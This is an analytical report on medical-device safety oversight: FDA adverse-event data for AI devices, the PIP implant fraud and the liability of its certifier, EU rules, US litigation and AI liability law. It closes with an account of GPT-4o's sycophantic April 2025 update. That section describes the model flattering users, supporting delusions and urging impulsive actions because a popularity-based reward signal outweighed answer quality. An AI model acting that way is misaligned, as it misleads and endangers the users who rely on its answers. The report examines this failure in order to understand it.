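In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 823 of the roughly 950 authorized AI devices, all of which had come through the 510(k) route. They found only 943 adverse-event reports on these devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a glucose monitor that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these were bad products, since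 their makers may have been more diligent about reporting.

Other counts are similarly low. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device in US Food and Drug Administration Databases* found 215 reports under product codes for stand-alone medical software between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2 percent of cleared AI devices had reported adverse events and 5.8 percent had been recalled. If faults in these products were usually discovered through adverse-event reports, more devices should have had reports than recalls.

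Babic and colleagues give good reasons to think that the reporting system misses much of what goes wrong with AI devices. Safety could also explain the low counts, since many of these devices assist a doctor who can catch a mistake, and software has no wires that can corrode.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73 percent did not show whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43 percent of reports on devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

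MAUDE's event categories can also confuse readers. The database listed two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, the device was not responsible for either. Another report involved an AI-assisted heart analysis that gave a patient a false all-clear. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer traced the error to an analyst, not the software, and Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label. That seems too strict, since the FDA wants reports of serious injuries that result from human error as well as from defects. But readers cannot tell from a count of injuries whether the AI contributed to them.

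A more basic problem is that an AI error may not look like a malfunction. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The program may have worked perfectly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Now suppose it gives the same 80 percent chance to 100 patients, and only 30 have the disease. If the program were right, about 80 would have it, and chance would typically move that number by only √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. The shortfall of 50 is more than twelve times that, so the program is wrong. But a doctor who saw only one of the healthy patients couldn't tell that from a single case, and so had no malfunction to report.

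The same is true when a program gets worse because its surroundings change. The patients may become older or sicker than those in the training data (covariate shift), or the link between symptoms and disease may change (concept drift). A program can also fail mainly in one ethnic group while its average performance looks fine. To find any of these problems, someone has to compare many predictions with what happened to the patients, much as a joint registry compares results from many hip implants. And if a program is merely useless, doctors will probably ignore it without telling anyone.

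The codes for describing a problem don't help much either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used an international scheme with 27 top-level categories of device problem, and one of them covers all software, from ordinary programs to AI systems.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months if they have significantly updated a program's training data or the conditions of its use have changed substantially. This would give the agency a reason to check performance before anyone was hurt. The agency would still need patients' outcomes to determine whether performance had declined, and a public database for general AI incidents would face the same difficulty.

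### MAUDE's planned replacement

In March 2026 the FDA announced that it would combine its separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products in one Adverse Event Monitoring System. It planned to move MAUDE into the new system in May. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a platform that also takes consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published by The Capitol Forum on July 15, still drew on MAUDE and described it as updated monthly, so the move seems to have taken longer than planned.

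According to Emergo by UL's *Medical device manufacturers first introduction FDA adverse event monitoring system*, the FDA's new system will include old device reports and process new ones in real time. That should shorten the wait between the FDA receiving a report and publishing it. It won't make up for a manufacturer filing six months late, and a better search page won't show how many people use each device.

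Since 2012 the FDA has been working on a national surveillance system that would search data from routine medical care for signs of trouble, so that the agency would not have to wait for someone to file a report. Congress provided money in 2019 to begin building it. In March 2025 the editorial accompanying the study by Everhart and colleagues still urged lawmakers to make such surveillance a priority.

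## PIP breast implants and the European rules that followed

Reporting rules depend on manufacturers keeping roughly honest records, which Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, did not do. For more than seven years it filled many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel, which its staff hid before inspections. By the time the French regulator discovered this in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a private German firm, had certified PIP's work, and French and German courts later disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should compensate the women.

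### The missing gel

PIP's silicone implants went on sale in France in April 2001. The company's certification file named a medical-grade gel from the supplier NuSil. The criminal investigation found that PIP had used a different gel from October 2002, according to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*). Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP decided around 2000 to switch gels to save money. PIP put industrial silicone in some implants and the approved gel in others, apparently at random, so a woman could find out which she had only by having them removed.

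Staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the computer records and hid the gel when they heard that an audit was coming. A former employee said the company kept two databases to fool the auditors, the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. But the French courts found that PIP had not falsified its records of NuSil purchases. Those records showed that it bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 silicone implants. Anyone who compared the two figures would have known that the implants contained something else.

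### How the fraud came out

France's health directorate (DGS) and its medical-products agency (AFSSAPS) later reviewed their own handling of the case. According to their *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012), inspectors found a significant number of discrepancies at PIP in June 2001, accepted the company's answers and did not return for almost nine years. Meanwhile, AFSSAPS relied on reports of harm. Health professionals sent it eight reports about PIP implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009, most of them about ruptures.

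The agency analysed the 2008 reports only in mid-2009, when it had PIP's sales figures. It maintained that PIP's rupture rate had looked similar to other manufacturers' until 2009, but that comparison was based on very few reports. After the scandal broke, the agency received 11 times as many reports in 21 months as in the previous nine years, and many described ruptures from 2008 or 2009. One surgeon had written to the agency repeatedly in those two years without getting a reply. The news site Mediapart reported that an unpublished internal review had concluded the agency should have acted in 2007, or 2008 at the latest. The agency denied concealing information, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

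The agency summoned PIP at the end of 2009, found some of its answers inconsistent, and sent two inspectors on March 16, 2010, after warning the company that they were coming. One of them, Jean-Christophe Born, later said that nobody had suspected fraud and they only wanted to understand the ruptures (Le Quotidien du Médecin). The inspectors uncovered the fraud, and the agency suspended sales and use of the implants on March 29. It issued advice for doctors and patients the next day.

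| | PIP breast implants |
|---|---|
| First internal record | By October 2002, when PIP was using the unapproved gel |
| Recognition | The same date, since the substitution was deliberate |
| Notice to the regulator | None from PIP; inspectors found the gel in March 2010 |
| Notice to doctors and patients | March 30, 2010, from the regulator |
| Public disclosure | March 2010, by the regulator |

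About 30,000 women in France had the implants. ANSM, the agency that replaced AFSSAPS, reported in *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013) that 14,990 of them had their implants removed by the end of 2012. Ruptures that doctors detected before removal surgery occurred after 6.3 years on average, while breast implants usually last more than ten. The gel irritated tissue in laboratory tests on rabbits. French and European experts found no link between the implants and the cancers that doctors had reported.

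In December 2011 French ministers asked surgeons to offer removal even to women without symptoms. Of the 10,900 women who had preventive removals, 21 percent had a rupture, leak or other problem that earlier examinations had missed, and the other 79 percent had implants that had not failed. Unlike Guidant's patients, the women could not weigh the risk of an operation against a known failure rate, because the gel varied from batch to batch.

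### Fraud is a different problem from delay

In December 2013 a court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other executives. Claims Journal (2013) reported that Mas received four years in prison, the maximum for aggravated fraud, and a fine of €75,000. An appeal court upheld the sentence in May 2016 and banned him for life from running a company or working in medical services, according to Euronews' *Jail term upheld for faulty breast implants company boss* (2016).

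Guidant and DePuy had evidence of harm and delayed acting on it. Reporting deadlines and outside review panels can help in such cases by limiting how long a company can weigh its evidence alone. These measures would not have stopped PIP, because a company that lies about what is in its product will not file an honest report on why the product broke.

To catch a fraud like PIP's, inspectors need evidence that the company does not control, such as a supplier's delivery records, a laboratory test on an implant bought from a clinic, or an employee willing to talk. The penalties for fraud and misjudgment should also differ. Prison is a reasonable punishment for deliberate fraud, but if engineers faced prison for every warning sign they misjudged, they would probably record fewer of them. Some cases, like Guidant's, involve both delay and deceit.

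### What TÜV Rheinland checked

In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body. Member states authorize these bodies, usually private firms, to check that products meet EU rules. For a high-risk device such as a breast implant, the notified body examines the design file and the factory's quality system, then returns for audits, usually every year, but it does not test each implant.

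According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never physically examined an implant or audited the business records. The French courts, however, found that TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The auditors had access to figures that would have exposed the fraud but did not act on them.

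The people who could have spotted the fraud also each had only part of the evidence. DGS and AFSSAPS's *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires* (2012) explains that a notified body sent its audit reports to the manufacturer and had to give information to the authority that appointed it only if asked. TÜV did not send its annual reports to the French agency. The agency collected the reports of ruptures, and TÜV argued in court that the rules did not entitle TÜV to receive them.

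PIP chose its notified body, TÜV, from a Europe-wide list and paid its fees. A strict auditor could therefore lose a customer to a more lenient one, while patients would be harmed if an auditor missed a fault. Certifiers also have reputations to protect, and French courts ruled against TÜV for carelessness, without finding that fees had influenced its auditors. But TÜV had little commercial reason to look harder than the rules required. Auditors of AI systems would have the same incentive to be lenient if developers hired them.

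### Should the certifier pay?

PIP was bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV.

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| December 2013 | Marseille criminal court | A victim of PIP's fraud |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | Must investigate if there are warning signs; liability is for national law |
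| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable for a limited period |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | At fault; damages to be reconsidered |

In the German case, Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the scandal, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not shown that her own implants contained industrial silicone. An appeal court held that TÜV owed her no duty because certification existed to help manufacturers sell their products.

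Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) rejected the appeal court's view, holding that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices. But it held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. The body must take all necessary steps only when there is evidence that a device may break the rules.

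The best evidence against PIP was in its business records, which TÜV had no general duty to read. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how a certifier that makes only announced visits could learn of such a fraud, except from public information. The German court ruled against Schmitt because, on the facts she had presented, TÜV neither knew nor should have known of the fraud before she received her implants.

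The French courts applied the same EU ruling to fuller evidence from the criminal investigation. Since the auditors had already been checking the purchasing department, the Cour de cassation treated the missing gel purchases as in themselves a warning sign that justified a surprise visit. The lower court had found that such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they expected auditors. DGS and AFSSAPS had doubted that even a surprise inspection would have uncovered such an elaborate fraud. The lower court's finding is more convincing, especially since AFSSAPS's own inspectors found the gel on a visit they had announced.

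The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence decided that 13,456 women could claim and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety, or about €40 million in all (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected another 6,205, nearly a third of the claimants, because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified. Three months later, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV liable and set payments of up to €6,000 for some of the women in its case.

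In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case but sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon. The Aix judges had made TÜV pay for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and, on their own findings, TÜV should have spotted it in November 2004. The correction is logical, but it could exclude women who received their implants before TÜV could have known, and the manufacturer, PIP, is insolvent.

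### What the 2017 regulation changed

The EU had begun revising its device rules in 2008, before the scandal, and adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017. Several of the regulation's provisions would have made PIP's fraud much harder.

Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they test samples or check production against the approved design. PIP used the wrong gel for more than seven years, so under this rule it would have had at least one surprise visit. For the highest-risk devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials bought matches the number of devices made. The French authorities had recommended this check in 2012. It would probably have caught PIP sooner than a surprise visit, because auditors can do it every year. The regulation also generally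 stops a lead auditor from covering the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

Other provisions address the slow recognition of problems. Each manufacturer must have a written plan for post-market surveillance. Makers of medium- and high-risk devices must also write periodic safety reports, every year for implants and other higher-risk products. The reports must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device, which gives reviewers the denominator that the French agency had to wait for.

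The regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, half the usual American limit. They have 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days to report a serious threat to public health. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, even if no single case would be reportable. Patients with most types of implant now receive a card identifying the model, which should spare them the problem that defeated the 6,205 women in Aix.

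### Delays, revisions and Britain

The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for manufacturers to replace older certificates to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Manufacturers already have to follow the new rules on surveillance and incident reports for those older products.

EUDAMED, the EU's central device database, is even further behind. Four of its six parts became compulsory in May 2026, covering companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance by national authorities. The part for incident reports did not, so national regulators still lacked a shared record that could help them notice when an implant ruptures a few times in each of several countries.

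In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would end the five-year limit on certificates, require periodic safety reports less often, and allow 30 days to report all but the most serious incidents. Parliament and the member states must agree before it becomes law. Ending routine renewals is probably the least worrying of these changes, because TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system in 2002, 2004 and 2007, and issued a new certificate for the implants in 2009, without discovering the fraud. Requiring safety reports less often would be more worrying, because it could delay the discovery of a rising failure rate.

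Britain had left the EU before the regulation took effect and kept rules based on the older directives. In June 2025 it introduced its own surveillance requirements for Great Britain, including written plans, periodic safety reports and the same limits of two, ten and 15 days.

### Did the new rules drive out useful devices?

Manufacturers and doctors complained that certification had become so slow and expensive that companies were withdrawing good products. Paediatric heart specialists were especially worried about catheters for newborns with rare heart defects, because sales are too small to cover the cost of new studies. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,000 applications under the regulation and issued about 2,000 certificates, while more than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

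Defenders of the regulation reply that a withdrawal does not prove a device was useful, since a company may drop a product because it sells badly or because the company cannot show that it works. This is a fair answer for a hip implant with dozens of competitors, but not for a catheter that has no substitute. For devices that treat rare conditions, EU guidance issued in 2024 sensibly lets notified bodies accept limited clinical evidence before sale if the manufacturer collects more afterwards. Patients then depend more on the manufacturer to do the later studies.

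## What lawsuits revealed and what liability cost

The public learned from lawsuits, not from regulators, that DePuy had estimated a 37 percent failure rate for the ASR hip and that Ethicon's staff had discussed by email what to leave out of the company's warnings. Suits have also won injured patients billions of dollars. Manufacturers reply that the cost discourages useful inventions. Some economists worry instead that a company required to disclose bad news will stop looking for it. AI developers now face the same questions, because courts and legislatures are still deciding whether people can sue over harm from a chatbot as they can over harm from an implant.

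### How a device lawsuit works

A patient who sues over an implant can make three main claims. In a design claim, the patient argues that the company's design makes every unit dangerous, which is how Loren Kransky won his case over the ASR hip. In a manufacturing claim, the patient argues that the company built their particular unit badly. In a failure-to-warn claim, the patient argues that the company knew or should have known of a risk and did not tell users or their doctors. Most American states let an implant maker meet its duty to warn by telling the doctor, so the patient usually has to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did. A company therefore has a strong defence if it can prove that surgeons already knew the risk, as Ethicon tried to do.

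Before trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. One patient's lawyer could rarely afford to read a large company's files. But since 1968, a panel of federal judges has been able to send similar cases from around the country to a single judge, who handles everything before trial. The lawyers can then share the cost of discovery among thousands of clients. Galasso and Luo (2024) report in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that patients filed 34,448 federal product-liability cases against makers of medical equipment in 2018, and that 97 percent of these were grouped this way.

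The judges in charge of the grouped cases end nearly 96 percent of them through dismissal or settlement, so few reach a jury. The median group takes about seven years. The cases that go to trial help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. A jury can award compensation and, if the company behaved badly enough, punitive damages. Kransky's jury did not find malice, so he received only compensation. The threat of punitive damages makes an incriminating email very valuable to a plaintiff and gives the company a reason to settle before jurors can read it.

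### Evidence that comes out late

DePuy's biostatistician, Paul Voorhorst, testified before Kransky's trial that the 37 percent estimate came from a study of about 550 ASR hips, according to MassDevice. The documents became public on January 18, 2013, a week before opening statements, when about 10,000 people were already suing, according to BioSpace's *Johnson & Johnson Study Predicted 37% Hip-Failure Rate*. DePuy had made the estimate more than a year earlier. In 2012, more than two years after the FDA refused to approve the resurfacing version, Meier reported that the email about the refusal was among thousands of company documents that plaintiffs' lawyers had gathered. For mesh, the Australian and Californian judgments that set out Ethicon's emails came in 2019 and 2020, at least 14 years after the company launched Prolift.

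Lawsuits provide poor warning of harm because discovery can't begin until a patient has been harmed, worked out the cause and found a lawyer. They are much better at establishing when somebody with authority understood a problem. Adverse-event reports seldom show this, but a witness under oath has to answer questions about it.

Even then, the answer may stay secret. Judges commonly let a company mark documents as confidential during discovery, and lawyers who receive them cannot share them with doctors, journalists or other patients. A judge can also seal documents filed with the court. If the case then settles, the public may never see them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the files can contain patients' medical records and real trade secrets. But a failure rate is not a medical record or a real trade secret, and the people who most need it are patients who still have the implant and are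 not part of the case. Both parties may still prefer secrecy, because the company avoids more lawsuits and the plaintiff may get more money. Florida bars court orders that conceal a public hazard, which seems a sensible minimum.

The largest sums came from settlements rather than verdicts. In 2013 DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 American patients who had already had their ASR hips replaced. That was more than eight times Guidant's criminal penalty, and roughly $80,000 for every ASR implanted in the United States, far more than a hospital pays for a hip. By 2019 the makers of pelvic mesh had agreed to pay nearly $8 billion to more than 100,000 women, an average of less than $80,000 each before legal fees. State penalties, such as California's against Johnson & Johnson, were separate. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) gives two other totals in 2023 dollars, $1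 billion for a Stryker hip and $3.2 billion for Dow Corning's breast implants.

### Why the route to market decides who can sue

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Under Supreme Court rulings, whether a patient's lawsuit under state law imposes such a requirement depends on how the device reached the market.

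Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her Medtronic pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker under its 510(k) process after reviewing only whether it was equivalent to an older device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue under state law because this clearance set no federal safety standard for the pacemaker, so a state verdict would not conflict with one.

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients claimed that a consultant had obtained clearance for bone screws by lying to the FDA about their purpose. The Court held that policing fraud on the FDA is the agency's job and that patients cannot sue over it under state law. Under that ruling, a patient could not have sued Guidant solely over its false report about its insulating sleeve.

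Charles Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery after a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's stricter route to market. Eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices ruled against him in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008). The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that approval blocks claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing or labelling, to the extent that they demand something the FDA did not. Patients still have a narrow opening to sue if the company broke a state rule that matches a federal one, for example by building the device differently from the approved design. Under *Buckman*, however, the claim cannot rest on the federal violation alone.

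| Device | Route to the US market | Claims over design and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Guidant's defibrillators | Premarket approval | Mostly blocked since 2008 |
| ASR XL hip | 510(k) clearance | Allowed |
| Ethicon's mesh | 510(k) clearance, though Prolift at first had none | Allowed |

Boston Scientific agreed in 2007 to pay up to $240 million to settle more than 8,000 claims over Guidant's devices, months before *Riegel* would have given the company a defence against many of them. Galasso and Luo found that suits over devices with premarket approval fell significantly after 2008, compared with suits over high-risk devices that had only been cleared.

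The case for pre-emption is that the FDA weighs a device's benefits for all patients against its harms, while a jury sees one injured person. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented in *Riegel*, replied that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients and had given no sign of wanting to take away their right to sue. The argument for pre-emption is persuasive for risks the FDA considered, but weak for a fault the manufacturer discovers later, like the short circuit Guidant found in 2002, because the agency could not have weighed a danger it had not been told about.

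### Does liability discourage invention?

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced grouped lawsuits in a device category, they compared its new products in that category during the suits with its record before and after, and with other companies and categories. In a year without active suits, a company had a 37 percent chance of applying to the FDA to sell a new device in an affected category. Active suits cut that chance by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. Competitors in the same category also slowed down, by about half as much.

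The effect was narrow and temporary. The researchers found no slowdown in other product categories and no drop in patents, and new products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the suits ended. Part of the delay may be tactical. Lawyers advise companies to be cautious about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because a plaintiff may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. If companies are delaying for this reason, faster litigation would get improved devices to patients sooner.

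Devices introduced during and after lawsuits also had fewer reports of deaths and injuries. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the researchers did not know how many people used each device.

The same study found that lawsuits became more likely when the number of public adverse-event reports about a device rose. Reports that the FDA's summary reporting programme kept out of MAUDE had no such effect. Industry insiders told the researchers that companies rarely used the programme to hide serious incidents, but the result shows that a company could gain from keeping reports out of public view even if the regulator had them all.

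A second study found that liability reduced innovation much more when it fell on suppliers. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers that earned little from implants concluded that the business was not worth the risk, and several stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. American companies' patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The published version (Galasso and Luo, 2022) reports no significant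 effect on the suppliers' own polymer patents.

In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The 2019 draft estimates that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure does not subtract any harm those devices would have done, so it is not the net cost of liability.

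Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could have a similar problem, because many start-ups may depend on a few large suppliers that become the obvious target for lawsuits when a start-up goes bankrupt. But an AI developer has far more control than DuPont did over whether the final product is safe, because DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic, while an AI developer trains much of the behaviour that its customers resell.

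Rogers studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for whole types of device. Class III devices are the riskiest, the reverse of the numbering for recalls. When 12 types moved from class III to class II, 510(k) clearance usually replaced premarket approval. Patents and new device submissions for those types rose by 140 to 315 percent compared with similar types whose rules had not changed. Serious adverse events showed no consistent change, although hospitalizations may have risen.

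More surprisingly, when devices moved from class II to class I, where most need no review, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent and deaths may have fallen too. Rogers attributes this to liability. In the 1990s a company could often defend itself in court by showing that it had complied with the class II rules, and deregulation removed that defence. The improvement was greater among large companies, which cannot easily escape a judgment through bankruptcy. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after that defence was gone, safety did not improve.

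This fits the theory well, but the safety data have a serious flaw. Responding to an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler pointed out in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* that MAUDE did not include manufacturers' reports until 1996, so the figures from before deregulation may come from a much less complete record. Rogers has since adjusted for the number of procedures for 15 of the device types and found similar results. This adjustment accounts for changes in how often doctors used the devices, but only partly for changes in reporting.

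The results also apply to old, familiar products that the FDA already considered relatively safe. Rogers estimates that relaxing the rules makes devices less safe until the device type is about 30 years old for a move to class II, or 63 years old for a move to class I. General-purpose AI models are much younger than that, so the study gives little support for relying on lawsuits alone to keep a new technology safe.

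### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider a company that can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. Customers cannot see the risk or whether the company has tested for it. If disclosure is voluntary, the company will publish good results and withhold bad ones. Silence makes customers somewhat suspicious, but they cannot tell a company that is withholding bad results from one that never tested.

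Compulsory disclosure stops companies from hiding bad results, but it also makes testing less attractive, so fewer companies test. The public then sees every result from fewer tests instead of only the good results from more tests. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they could not find a simple way to say when.

An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of a hidden defect, and the manufacturer can pay 1 for a test that would find it. If the test finds the defect, the manufacturer must disclose it, at a cost of 20. If the manufacturer does not test and someone else exposes the defect, the manufacturer pays 100. Let q be the chance that someone else exposes the defect if it exists.

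Expected cost of testing: 1 + (0.2 × 20) = 5

Expected cost of not testing: 0.2 × q × 100 = 20q

The manufacturer tests only if 20q is greater than 5, so q must exceed 25 percent. Halving the cost of disclosure to 10 reduces the expected cost of testing to 3, and the manufacturer then tests if q exceeds 15 percent. Most of the original cost came from having to report the result.

Several measures can change the calculation without letting companies keep secrets. One is a larger penalty. If being caught costs 200, the original threshold falls to 12.5 percent. A registry raises q, because outsiders will probably find a bad implant whether or not its maker tests it. The law can also reduce the liability that disclosure creates. Galasso and Luo note that US law generally keeps mandatory device reports out of evidence in civil suits, for fear that companies and hospitals would otherwise report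 less. Finally, a regulator can order the test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, but they doubt regulators know enough to do this well.

Their concern also disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who know they will be fully compensated have no reason to care about the risk, so bad news does not reduce sales. If customers can protect themselves by using the product differently, the company gains by warning them. Implant patients receive far less than full compensation, as the mesh settlements show, and money cannot fully make up for chronic pain.

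The argument applies only to tests that a company can choose not to run. It does not justify withholding complaints, which arrive whether or not the company wants them. Guidant learned of its short circuits from failed devices, and Ethicon's complaints department received thousands of reports about mesh. A duty to pass on such information could still discourage a company from investigating further.

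### AI liability in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Companies cannot claim under it, so a business would need another legal basis to sue over servers damaged by an AI agent.

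The directive addresses problems familiar from the implant cases. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, but the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must also presume a defect unless the developer proves otherwise. A developer remains responsible for faults it introduces through updates after sale. Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

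American law is less settled. In May 2025, Florida federal judge Anne Conway ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts. The company, Character.AI, later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have also refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

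The line between design and ideas will be hard to draw, because a chatbot harms people through words, and its design determines which words it produces. Developers also dispute what they owe to outsiders. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against the company in October 2026. A state that sues under a consumer-protection law, as California did over mesh, does not have to show that a chatbot is a product.

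Congress could change much of this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 that would override state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from that September that would also override them, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Senators disagreed about how far to go, and late that month Congress seemed unlikely to act before the November elections, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*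 reports that other senators want more liability, including criminal liability, for companies that make or use advanced AI.

If Congress wants to replace state AI rules but let injured people sue, it should say so explicitly in the law. The 1976 device law referred only to state "requirements", and 32 years later the Supreme Court held in *Riegel* that the word covered patients' lawsuits as well as state regulations. Under that ruling, device makers must still put a product through the FDA's most demanding review before they gain protection from suits. If a law gave AI developers the same protection without a comparable review, neither a regulator nor a jury would examine the product.

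## What OpenAI learned and disclosed about GPT-4o's effect on users

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is the AI model whose history most resembles an implant's. Hundreds of millions of people used it through ChatGPT, and some of them, or their families, now blame it for suicides and delusions. In April 2025 an update made the model so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a frank account of the mistake. The company has disclosed much less about when it learned that users in crisis might be at risk.

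### An update that flattered its users

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's pursuit of human approval in place of better answers. VentureBeat (2025) reported that, after the April update, users complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

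Part of the cause was how OpenAI trains its models. The model writes answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 3 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 4 and 9. If quality counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest answer wins 7 to 5. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins 6.5 to 5.5. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had a similar effect when combined, weakening the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

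### What the testers noticed

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also received the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. But some expert testers who spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

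OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the checks did not include that work either. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than its testers' conflicting impressions.

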